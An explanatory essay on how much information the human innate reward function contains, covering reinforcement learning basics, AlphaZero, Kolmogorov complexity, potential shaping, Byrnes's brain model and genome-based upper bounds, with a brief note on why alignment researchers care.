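# How much information the human reward function contains, and how it might be recovered from brains and behaviour

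## Reward functions in machines and in brains

A reward function is a rule that assigns one or more numbers to what happens to an agent, and these numbers drive its learning. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies machines that learn to act by trial and error. The field took its name and some of its ideas from the psychology of animal learning. Some neuroscientists apply the term to brains. On their account, evolution gave humans circuits that mark some events as good (sugar on the tongue) and others as bad (a burnt hand), and a person's other wants develop from these over a lifetime. The innate reward function is the part of the human reward function that the genome builds. Nobody has written it down, but researchers have tried to estimate how long the description would be, and they disagree about whether anyone could recover it by watching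 people or recording from their brains.

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, such as a program, a robot or an animal. At each step the agent is in a state, which is everything about the current situation that affects what comes next (in chess, roughly the position on the board). It then takes an action, which may change the state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function scores what happens at each step, while the value function gives the total future reward the agent expects from a given state. Someone walking to a bakery gets little reward at that moment, but their state has high value because they expect to eat soon. Later rewards usually count for a little less in this total. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now.

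Many algorithms learn values from the reward prediction error, which is the reward the agent gets, plus the future reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected before. When the error is positive, things have gone better than expected, and the algorithm raises its estimate of the value of the state the agent has just left.

### One line of reward, millions of parameters

Chess shows how little information a reward function needs to contain. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with the rules of the game and a neural network full of random numbers, and learned by playing against itself. It got a reward only when a game ended, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so even capturing a queen brought no reward during play.

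The network takes in a position and puts out two things, a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the final result (v). A search procedure uses both to explore how the game might continue, and arrives at better move probabilities (π). Once the game is over and its result (z) is in, the training algorithm adjusts the network's numbers (θ) to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

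The first term pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities towards those the search found, and the third keeps the numbers in the network small. The reward enters directly only through z. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that new games keep replacing old ones in the training queue, so the network learns from better and better play. After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and the fully trained version lost none of its hundred games against Stockfish.

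The programmers of Stockfish at that time had written chess values into it: points for material, tables for where each piece stands, and terms for king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, with weights they tuned partly by hand. AlphaZero had no such list. Its network learned whatever it came to encode about queens or exposed kings by predicting and pursuing the final +1. If the two signs were swapped, so that a loss earned +1, the same algorithm would learn to lose.

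The main body of AlphaZero's network has about 22.4 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It has 19 blocks of two convolutional layers each, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and each layer has 256 filters of 3 by 3, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Each filter covers 256 channels, so the total is 38 × 256 × 256 × 9. Later chess networks are bigger, but the rule that scores a game has not grown. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, took their training games from an AlphaZero-style run whose network, a transformer (the design behind today's language models), had roughly 100 million parameters. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained newer networks for the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero on stored games instead of by reinforcement learning directly, but those networks still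 learn to predict a win, a draw or a loss.

The sizes of the rule and the network can be compared in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and eight bits make a byte, which is enough to store one ordinary character of text. AlphaZero's rule, written as "1 if win else -1 if loss else 0", has 31 characters and so takes 248 bits. The network's 22.4 million weights, at a common size of 32 bits each, take about 717 million bits, nearly three million times as many.

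That ratio is unreliable for two reasons. A trained network rarely needs all 32 bits of every parameter. More importantly, the rule is this short only for someone who already has a program that implements the rules of chess and can tell when a game is won. Every estimate of the human reward function also depends on how much the reader of the description already has.

### Innate rewards and learned ones

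An animal has no programmer to supply its reward, so the reward signal has to come from inside the animal. Sugar, for example, is rewarding only because some circuit in the animal responds to it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward arrives from the outside world, "seriously misleading" for animals. They therefore count part of the animal's own body and brain, including whatever produces the reward signal, as an internal environment for the part that learns.

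Primary rewards, in their terms, are the ones evolution hard-wired. The usual examples are sweetness, warmth and company, with pain as a negative one. Secondary rewards become rewarding through experience, because they predict primary ones. Money is the clearest example, since babies don't value banknotes more than other paper. Valuing a colleague's respect also depends on learning what a colleague is, although some liking for other people's approval may well be innate. In reinforcement learning terms, secondary rewards are part of the value function. Similarly, when AlphaZero loses a queen, it receives no negative reward, but its estimate of the result drops.

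Primary rewards are not always easy to distinguish from predictors of reward. Sweetness could be a reward in itself, or a very early and reliable predictor of a later reward such as nourishment. Singh and colleagues class curiosity and play as primary, even though both look like things we learn to enjoy for their benefits. Their reason is that animals and people explore and play without first learning that it gets them food.

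### Fitness, reward, values and behaviour

Discussions of what humans are "built to want" often fail to distinguish four things that can conflict. For example, a man at an office birthday party might turn down a slice of cake.

Reproductive fitness is a measure of how many descendants someone leaves. People presumably like sweet things because those of their ancestors who sought out sugar got more calories and on average left more surviving children. But eating a particular slice of cake today will have no effect on how many children a person has.

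Evolution gave humans an innate reward function. Among much else, it includes a brain circuit that responds to sweetness on the tongue, and responds more strongly when the person is hungry. This circuit does not respond to reproductive success, and at the moment of tasting it hardly responds to calories, which is why people buy diet drinks.

His adult values include staying healthy and keeping a promise to his wife to lose weight. He had to learn what promises and blood sugar are, and he now cares about both, whether or not anyone could trace that caring to something innate.

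His behaviour is refusing the cake, but a colleague who sees this cannot tell whether he dislikes cake, has just had lunch or has made a promise. If he comes back at five o'clock to finish the leftovers, his behaviour will conflict with his values too. Describing behaviour can also take far more information than describing the aim behind it. Most people who play chess online are presumably just trying to win, but a 79-million-parameter network that Monroe and colleagues trained to predict their moves still does so correctly only 57.1 per cent of the time.

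Perhaps the least intuitive mismatch is the one between fitness and reward, since evolution selects for fitness but does not reward it directly. One reason, given by the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone in the magazine Asterisk, is that an animal that had to learn from the signal "you failed to survive" would already be dead. Animals instead evolved rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and social bonds.

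Singh and colleagues found the same mismatch in a simulation where timing was no obstacle. Their agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 6 by 6 squares, with food in one corner and water in another, both in new places each lifetime. Every step on which it is not hungry adds one to its fitness. Water adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each a table of four numbers:

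| State of the agent | Reward in the best table found |
|---|---|
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −0.05 |

The obvious choice, rewarding only what counts towards fitness, did worse than the best table. That table slightly lowers a hungry agent's reward, by 0.04, when it is also thirsty, although thirst is not part of the definition of fitness. Every table that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst. The size of the penalty mattered, because some tables made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent kept itself hydrated but ate too little throughout its life.

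In this toy world, picking one table out of 3,240 takes just under 12 bits, since 12 yes-or-no questions can separate 4,096 options. The agent has to learn more than that. It needs a value for each of 6 actions in each of 144 states, or 864 numbers, and must relearn them whenever the food and water move. But 12 bits are enough only because the simulation already supplies the sensors for hunger and thirst, which a genome also has to specify.

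### Two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has proposed where in the brain an innate reward function would be, and much of the later argument about its size assumes his proposal. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and most of the striatum. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning that the genome specifies its architecture and learning rules, but its content starts out more or less random and its early outputs are useless to the animal. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger, body temperature and hormones. This subsystem is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and sends the learning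 subsystem the rewards and other training signals that shape what it learns.

In Byrnes's model, squirrels and humans have much the same kind of cortex, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn to gossip because their steering subsystems reward different things. The steering subsystem also processes sensory input separately from the cortex. The visual cortex has to learn what a face looks like, whereas the superior colliculus, in the brainstem, has cruder detectors for faces, movement and threats that work without that learning. The model requires this duplication because a gene cannot wire a reflex to a cortical neuron whose meaning depends on what the animal learns. For the same reason, innate circuits need some way to respond to learned concepts, and Byrnes proposes that they do so through learned predictors he calls thought assessors.

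All this is a hypothesis. Marblestone finds it persuasive but describes it in Asterisk as "far from validated in its details". Its most contested part is the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects agreement from computational neuroscientists in the connectionist tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, and opposition from most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. If the opponents are right, some of what evolution specified about human wants may be in the cortex, and a count of bits that covers only the hypothalamus and brainstem would be too low.

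### Whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all

Neuroscientists also disagree about the extent to which the brain does reinforcement learning. The best-known evidence that it does is that the activity of some dopamine neurons closely resembles a reward prediction error. Much of the disagreement is about how broadly to define "reinforcement learning".

Psychologists were talking about reinforcement long before computer scientists were. On their broad definition, an animal learns by reinforcement if it comes to repeat actions with good consequences and drop those with bad ones. Human brains clearly meet this definition, but so do headless cockroaches, which in one experiment learned to hold a leg up to avoid a shock. Meeting the broad definition therefore reveals little about brains in particular. On a narrow definition, a reinforcement learner gets its reward from the environment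 and maximises an exponentially discounted sum of it, as in the textbook algorithms. A neuroscientist using this definition can reasonably deny that the brain is a reinforcement learner, because the brain computes its rewards internally and need not discount future rewards exponentially.

Byrnes accepts that the matter is controversial but prefers to use the term "reinforcement learning" broadly, because he thinks computer scientists would apply it to a brain-like algorithm. For estimating the size of the reward function, the label seems less important than the more modest factual claim that innate circuits compute signals that steer what the rest of the brain learns. Someone who dislikes the word "reward" can still accept that claim. A harder problem is that there may be many such signals, each training a different part of the brain. The reward function would then return a long list of numbers,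 and its description would have to cover all of them.

### Why alignment researchers ask about its size

Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, are interested in the human reward function as a possible model. Byrnes expects engineers to eventually build machines that learn the way brains do. The source code of such a machine would include a reward function, and he argues that the wrong one would produce a machine with no concern for whether people live or die. The human reward function does lead to compassion, at least in many people. Researchers could hope to work it out, check it and decide which parts to leave out, such as spite, if its description ran to a few thousand lines, but if it ran to billions of unrelated numbers, they could at best train an approximation that nobody could read. Many AI researchers, however, expect large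 language models to reach general intelligence without a brain-like design, and Marblestone concedes that, if they are right, they would learn little about safety from Byrnes's model.

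## How the length of a reward function is measured

The 248 bits for AlphaZero's scoring rule can't be compared with the 12 bits for the best table in the hunger-and-thirst simulation, because the first figure comes from counting the characters in a line of code and the second from counting the yes-or-no questions needed to pick one table from a list of 3,240. An estimate for humans needs a measure that works equally well for code, tables of numbers and brain circuits. The usual choice is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program any other computer can).

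Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. As Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) define it in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, the complexity of an object x is

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

where U is the universal computer, p is a program written in zeros and ones, and |p| is its length in bits. A million zeros in a row have a low complexity, since a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program can do much better than list them. For a reward function R, the object is the full table of rewards it gives, and K(R) is the length of the shortest program that produces this table.

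Usually the reader of a description already knows something. If W is a model of the world that the program can consult for free, the conditional complexity of R is

K(R|W) = min{|p| : U(p, W) = R}

Both of the figures above are upper limits on conditional complexities, with the chess program as W in one case and the simulation's sensors and list of candidate tables in the other. Whatever W supplies still has to come from somewhere, because one way to describe R from scratch is to describe W first and then describe R to someone who has W:

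K(R) ≤ K(R|W) + K(W) + a small overhead

The overhead mainly marks where one program ends and the other begins, and it grows only with the logarithm of the shorter part's length.

K(R|W) depends heavily on the choice of W. A complete physical model of the world would include people and their brains, so describing the human reward function would take little more than directions for finding a hypothalamus. A more useful W for measuring the reward function's length includes senses and concepts but leaves out the reward circuits. The specification complexity of a reward function is its conditional complexity with both W and the programming language stated.

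### The choice of language

The language matters because K depends on the computer U. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof is that a V program will run on U with an interpreter for V in front of it, which adds the same length to every program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where one constant bounds the difference in description length for all objects and becomes negligible once the objects are long enough.

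Reward functions may not be long enough for the choice of language to be unimportant. Kolmogorov expected "reasonable" languages to disagree by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically a definite number. A few hundred bits would hardly affect a reward function of 100,000 bits, but could be more than AlphaZero's entire rule. Kolmogorov's figure was also only an expectation. The standard Python interpreter takes up several megabytes, or tens of millions of bits, and although a much shorter one would work, nobody knows how short the shortest is.

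If any language is allowed, a reward function can have any length. *LT^2C^2* (2013), a paper on the complexity of short sequences, points out that for any given sequence there is some machine on which its complexity is minimal. Somebody could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the entire human reward function. Most people would call that cheating, but it's hard to say exactly what rule it breaks. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say that what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. So "the human reward function takes N bits" means little unless we know whether these are bits of Python, of a wiring diagram or of DNA, which cells read with their own machinery.

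### Why every figure is an upper bound

Even with the language settled, no program can compute K for every object. The argument is a version of Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words" defines that integer in ten. Suppose a program could compute K. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a billion bits. This longer program might be only a few thousand bits long, since the number "a billion" itself needs only about 30. But it would describe a string that has no description of a billion bits or fewer, which is a contradiction, so the original program cannot exist.

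Trying out all the shorter programs doesn't work either, because some of them run forever and no general method can identify which. A computer can instead alternate between them, running each for a few steps at a time, and record the length of the shortest one that has produced x so far. This length eventually falls to K(x), but nobody can tell when that has happened.

In practice, then, people write a description and measure its length. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) explains that the length of a losslessly compressed output is an upper bound on K. A fair count also includes the instructions for decompressing it. AlphaZero's 248 bits are also an upper bound, but a loose one. If "win" and "loss" are each 1 when true and 0 when false, "win-loss" gives the same three rewards in 8 characters, or 64 bits. If the reader knows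 only that each of three results gets +1, 0 or −1, five bits are enough to specify the rule, because there are 27 possible rules.

Lower bounds are much harder to get. Chaitin proved in 1971 that if a fixed set of true axioms is strong enough for arithmetic and a computer can list its theorems, there is a constant above which the axioms cannot prove a lower bound on the complexity of any particular string. Almost all long strings have complexity above that constant. A correct 50,000-bit description of the human reward function would show that 50,000 bits are enough, but years of failing to find a shorter one would be some evidence, not proof, that none exists.

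### A hundred squares and one friend

For example, a robot on a board of 10 by 10 squares might have a reward function that gives each square either a 1 or a 0. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such functions, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 100 bits, one for each square. If the reader already knows that exactly one square has a reward, only 100 options remain, and specifying one takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the reader knows instead that the rewarded squares form a solid rectangle, there are 55 ways to place its left and right edges and 55 ways to place its top and bottom, which gives 3,025 rectangles, or about 11.6 bits.

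A reader who doesn't know which type of table to expect needs that information too. Two bits at the front could distinguish "single square", "rectangle" and "full table", which raises the lengths to 8.6, 13.6 and 102 bits. This language gives orderly tables much shorter descriptions and the others slightly longer ones. No language can shorten them all, because there are fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs of under 90 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand can have one. The human reward function would be like the arbitrary table if evolution had to set a reward for each possible situation separately, and more like the rectangle if evolution produced a few rules that cover many situations.

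Suppose the robot now has a camera and is rewarded for being near a friend. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, far too many for any physical object to store a table with an entry for each. A program that recognises the friend would be much shorter than the table, but it would have to work from any angle, in poor light and after a haircut. Engineers generally train networks with millions of parameters to do this, and nobody has found a way to do it in a page of code.

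If the robot already has a world model W with a concept of this friend, the reward function is "1 when this concept is active, otherwise 0". Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits. The information about faces and haircuts is now part of W. A person learns most of W, so the genome doesn't have to contain it. But the 20-bit figure assumes a numbered list of concepts, which doesn't exist when the genome starts to build a brain.

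### Different rewards, same best policy

K(R) can also be misleading because very different reward functions can call for the same behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the best-known case in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a score, called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, add the difference between the two scores to its reward:

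R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount per step. This change, known as potential shaping, leaves the best policy as it was. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each step:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. If the path goes on forever, γ is below 1, and the scores are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

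The effect on length can be large. Suppose the robot's reward is a single square, which takes 6.6 bits to specify, and Φ gives each of the 100 squares a random score from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits per square. The obvious description of R′ takes about 807 bits, and for nearly all choices of Φ no description is much shorter. The best policy is unchanged, but someone who found only R′ in the robot's memory might think the robot had very complicated preferences.

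The more useful quantity is therefore the length of the shortest reward function in a class of equivalent ones. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) describes a practical version of this idea. The user decides which rewards to treat as equivalent and chooses a measure of simplicity, and an algorithm then searches for the simplest equivalent reward so that people can examine it instead of the original. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are safe for most purposes, since neither changes how a reward function ranks policies. If a reward will be used for only one task, the user can also allow any change that preserves the best policies in that task, which widens the class and may make its shortest member shorter.

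A brain may contain one of the longer reward functions in this class. Engineers add shaping rewards because they can speed up learning, for instance by rewarding a robot for each step in the right direction. Evolution could have done the same, especially since no animal lives long enough to find its best policy. Counting the brain's reward circuits would then overestimate the minimum length. Shaping also complicates attempts to measure reward in the brain, because a reward prediction error is itself a shaped reward, with the value function as Φ.

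### Is the reward function the shortest description of a task?

Ng and Russell called the reward function, rather than the policy, the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes with approval. Mindermann and Armstrong also say that the reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy, especially in tasks that involve planning. Whether it is more succinct depends on what counts as a description.

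The robot from the earlier example, with its single rewarded square, moves one square at a time in any of four directions until it reaches that square.

| | Written out as a table | Written as a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | 100 bits | The position of the square |
| Best policy | 200 bits, at 2 bits a move | The position, and "step towards it" |
| Value function | 800 bits, at 8 bits a number | The position, and a formula for how value falls with distance |

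As tables, the three have quite different lengths, and the reward function is the shortest. As rules, they all need the same 6.6 bits for the position plus a few words. This is no accident. Anyone who has the world model, the reward function and a planner (a procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour) can work out the best policy, so that

K(π|W) ≤ K(R|W) + K(planner) + a small overhead

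where π is the best policy. A planner can be a short program that tries everything. The 717 million bits of AlphaZero's network are therefore nowhere near the Kolmogorov complexity of good chess. A program that contains the rules, the scoring rule and an instruction to search every line of play to its end would fit on a few pages and play perfectly. No computer could ever finish running it. On Kolmogorov's measure, then, the reward function for chess is only a little shorter than the best policy. The claim is much stronger if the policy has to come up with a move before the players die.

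Some mathematical results support this stronger version. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, built a task in which the agent sees a logical formula with yes-or-no variables. It can give up on its first move, for a reward of 0.5, or set the variables one by one and receive 1 if the formula comes out true. The reward function is simple to compute because checking a finished answer is easy. But the best first move depends on whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving it.

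In Feng and Zhong's second task, the agent evaluates the gates of a logic circuit one at a time and gets a reward if the final gate outputs 1. The reward function and the best policy are both simple, but the value function is harder to represent, because predicting the total reward from the start requires knowing what the whole circuit will output. Based on their tasks, they suggest that a task's rules and rewards are the easiest to represent, followed by the best policy and then the value function. They designed the tasks to show these differences in difficulty, so the results prove that the differences can exist but not that they are typical.

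Some evidence comes from tasks that were not designed for this purpose. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on several robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The networks' error was consistently lower when they approximated the reward function and the physics than when they approximated the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state.

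The policy can be shorter than the reward function, though. For example, a building might have 100 rooms with two levers in each. The left lever pays nothing, and the right one pays between 1 and 128 coins, with no pattern from room to room. Both levers open the door to the same next room. The reward function takes 700 bits, at 7 bits a room, but the best policy is just "pull the right lever". Potential shaping does little to shorten the reward function, because it adds the same amount to both levers in a room and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

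If all that matters is the best policy in this building, "1 for the right lever, 0 for the left" is an equivalent reward function and almost as short as the policy. Mindermann and Armstrong show that something similar is always possible. Given any policy, let the reward be 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. The policy is then optimal, and the reward function is only slightly longer than the policy. (This is also one reason why a preference for simple explanations doesn't reveal what a person wants.)

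But the substitute loses information that the 700 bits contain. If the agent could choose which rooms to enter, it would need the actual payouts to decide where to go. Similarly, a person needs to know how much worse a burn is than a scratch when they have to accept one of them, though not when they can easily avoid both. A reward function that still works in new situations therefore needs a fairly narrow class of equivalent rewards, which makes its description longer.

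### Short programs that take too long

As with chess, a short program for a reward function can be useless if it is too slow. "Reward whatever leads to more descendants" is much shorter than any list of tastes, pains and social pleasures, but to apply it to a slice of cake, an animal would have to work out how eating the slice would affect its number of descendants. A more extreme program could start from the laws of physics and an early state of the universe, simulate everything up to the first humans and copy out their reward circuits. It would need extra bits to specify the chance events along the way and where to look in the simulation, but it might still be shorter than a direct description of the circuits. If so, K(R) would be at most the length of that program, which would have little to do with how much information evolution had to put into a genome.

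Even in a very small problem, a function that a short program can compute may need a very large circuit to compute it quickly. In one of the tasks that Zhu and colleagues analyse, an agent flips two of n switches at a time and gets a reward when all of them are off. Flipping two switches never changes whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, so the agent can succeed only if it starts with an even number on. A one-line program can check this, but a circuit with a fixed number of layers needs a number of gates that grows exponentially with n. Innate circuits in the brain probably face a similar limit on depth, because a neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a reaction that takes a tenth of a second has time for perhaps a few dozen steps in a row.

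There are ways to include running time in the measure. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) uses two of them:

Kt = length + log(running time)

KT = length + running time

Kt, which comes from work by Leonid Levin, penalizes long running times very little. A simulation of 10⁵⁰ steps adds only about 166 bits, so the program that simulates history could still be the best description. KT adds the full 10⁵⁰, which rules that program out. A strict time limit suits an animal better than either measure, because all that matters about a circuit's speed is whether it produces its output in time. The quantity to estimate is then the length of the shortest program that, given W, computes some member of the class of equivalent reward functions within that limit.

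A time limit can make the shortest description longer, but never shorter. An innate detector for sweetness takes up more space in the genome than a general rule about descendants would, but it responds while the food is still in the mouth. In principle, the limit also makes the length of the shortest description computable, because a search can abandon any program that runs over time. But even searching all programs of up to 100 bits would mean running more than 10³⁰ of them, so the figures obtained in practice are still upper bounds.

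## The genome as an upper limit

The genome sets an upper bound on the length of the innate reward function, and we can calculate that bound without writing the function out. The genome builds this function, so the DNA in a fertilised egg already contains a description of it. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole sequence takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes (MB).

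Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, reached a much smaller figure in a published conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander. He supposed that 90 per cent of the genome is junk and that a tenth of the rest is "neural wiring algorithms":

750 MB × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.5 MB = 60 million bits

Both tenths are guesses, which he introduced with "let's say" and did not defend. His argument holds whether the code that wires the brain takes 7.5 MB or 75 MB. Either size is tiny compared with an adult brain's perhaps 100 trillion synapses, and anything innate, such as a talent for noticing cheats, has to fit into that code. A bound on the reward function, however, depends on the accuracy of both guesses. The 7.5 MB also covers much more than reward, including the cortex's learning rules, the reflexes and the control of the heart.

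In a recorded talk, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued from the genome's size. He separates human values from the things that generate them. Only the generators have to fit in the genome, so adult values may or may not have a similar limit. One viewer summed up his conclusion as a limit of tens or hundreds of things about as complex as a fuzzy face detector. Without guessing which DNA wires the brain, we can only set a looser limit of tens of megabytes for all functional DNA, or hundreds for the whole genome.

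### How much of the DNA matters

Two bits a base is an overestimate because the genome is full of repeats. About half of it consists of transposable elements, stretches of DNA that have spread by copying themselves. But most of the copies are old and have picked up many mutations, so they compress less well than exact copies would. The best compression programs get the sequence down to roughly 1.6 bits a base, or 600 MB. Once one person's genome is stored, adding a second person's takes only a few megabytes, so any genetic difference between their innate rewards has to fit in that space.

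Leaving out DNA that has no function saves far more, but how much depends on what "function" means. The ENCODE project found biochemical activity in about 80 per cent of the genome, but DNA can be active without being useful. Evolutionary geneticists usually count a stretch of DNA as functional if selection removes mutations from it, which they call purifying selection or constraint.

Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, measured constraint by looking for stretches of DNA without insertions or deletions. Where DNA does nothing, it can gain or lose a few letters anywhere without harm. In such DNA, these changes appear at fairly random intervals when two species' genomes are compared, so long stretches without one are rare. Real genomes have many more long stretches than this predicts, and the excess gives an estimate of how much of the genome selection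 protects.

Only 2.2 per cent of the human genome has kept this protection in both humans and mice since the two lineages split. More closely related species share more, because DNA gains and loses function over time. Half of the functional DNA outside protein-coding genes turns over in about 130 million years, whereas the same turnover in coding DNA would take over a billion. Rands and colleagues extrapolated to the present and estimated that 8.2 per cent of the human genome is functional, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 per cent. That range corresponds to 220 to 286 million bases, or 55 to 72 MB at two bits per base, so Yudkowsky's guess of a tenth was only slightly high.

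Later comparisons give a wider range. According to *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, about 13 per cent of the genome shows some constraint across 240 species of mammals, but only 3.53 per cent passes a strict statistical threshold. Such broad comparisons can miss DNA that became useful recently. *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* describes regulatory stretches that selection has preserved specifically in primates. In a sample of 141,456 people, the genes these stretches probably control had fewer disabling mutations than expected by chance, which suggests that selection still protects those genes.

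Even protected DNA probably holds less than two bits a base. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point out that different sequences can often do the same job. For instance, three letters of coding DNA have 64 possible forms, which specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Choosing among 21 options takes about 4.4 bits instead of 6, or under 1.5 bits a base.

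Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, give a deeper reason to distrust counts of protected sites. Their own version of the count takes 7 per cent of 700 MB and gets 49 MB, enough for about 80 English books. They then show that this method can fail badly in the NK model, a standard simulation of evolution. In the most extreme version of the model, the effect of a letter at any site depends on the letters at all the others. A population starts with a random genome and gains helpful mutations until no single change would help. With 5 million sites, this happens after about 17 mutations. Any single change is then harmful, so selection protects every site and the count gives 10 million bits. Yet all but about 17 of the letters are the random ones the population started with.

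Real genomes are presumably less entangled than this, but their sites do interact. The 10 million bits are a huge overestimate of what selection has contributed. But someone trying to copy what a particular species finds rewarding might still need the accidents. If people's liking for sugar relative to salt settled at an arbitrary strength, and other genes then evolved to suit it, that strength would still be part of the human reward function.

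### Separating brain from body

No measurement supports Yudkowsky's other guess, that a tenth of functional DNA wires the brain, and it isn't clear what a geneticist would measure. Most human genes are active somewhere in the brain, but nearly all of these are active in other organs too. Genes can also affect reward by acting outside the brain. Fat cells, for example, make the hormone leptin, which acts on the hypothalamus to reduce hunger, and children without a working copy of the leptin gene are constantly ravenous. Someone listing the genes that wire the brain would probably leave this one out, yet it clearly affects how rewarding food is. Cats are indifferent to sugar because they lack a working version of one gene for the sweet receptor on the tongue.

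One commenter on Wentworth's talk used the thyroid, a gland in the neck that affects mood, as an example of this problem. The commenter therefore rejected the idea that an estimate can ignore the genes humans share with plants.

A strict upper limit has to count every gene that a reward circuit depends on, including those for the general upkeep of cells, which means more or less the whole functional genome. A smaller figure makes sense only if something is taken as given, such as a working human body without its reward circuits. In the terms of conditional complexity, that body is part of W, and the figure depends on where the line is drawn between the body and the reward circuits.

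The table shows what happens to the estimate when each factor changes. The brain's share is a guess in every row.

| Functional share of the genome | Brain's share of that | Bits per base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.53% (mammals, strict threshold) | 10% | 2 | 2.6 MB |
| 8.2% (Rands and colleagues) | 10% | 1 | 3.1 MB |
| 8.2% | 10% | 2 | 6.2 MB |
| 10% (Yudkowsky) | 10% | 2 | 7.5 MB |
| 13% (mammals, any constraint) | 10% | 2 | 9.8 MB |
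| 8.2% | 50% | 2 | 31 MB |
| 8.2% | 100% | 2 | 62 MB |
| 80% (ENCODE) | 100% | 2 | 600 MB |

Selection-based estimates of the functional share of the genome differ by less than a factor of four. Nobody has measured the brain's share, which could change the result by a factor of ten.

### How fast selection can add information

Evolution had to get all this information into the genome, which suggests another way to limit it. Motoo Kimura, in 1961, was one of the first population geneticists to treat natural selection as a process that gathers information, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. He and later authors asked how many bits a population can gain per generation, given how unequally its members reproduce. Hledík and colleagues measure this inequality, the cost of selection, as

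C = Σ x · w · log₂ w

where x is the share of the population with a certain genotype, w is the expected number of offspring for that genotype divided by the population average, and the sum runs over all genotypes. If half the population leaves no offspring and the other half leaves twice the average, C is ½ × 2 × log₂ 2, or one bit. On the early results of Kimura and of Robert Worden (1995), a genome can gain at most C bits per generation, so even this drastic selection would add only one.

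David MacKay later showed that sexual reproduction can speed up the gain, since it lets helpful mutations from different ancestors come together in one descendant. Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound, in which the gain per generation is at most

k · N · C

where N is the population size and k is 2 if selection acts on both parents of each child. The bound is higher than the early one by a factor of kN, but a population can approach it only when selection at each site is weak. Strong selection wastes most of its effect on how quickly a gene variant spreads, when all that counts for the final information is whether it spreads. In the extreme case, where only carriers of a new variant reproduce and it takes over in one generation, the gain falls back to one bit per unit of cost.

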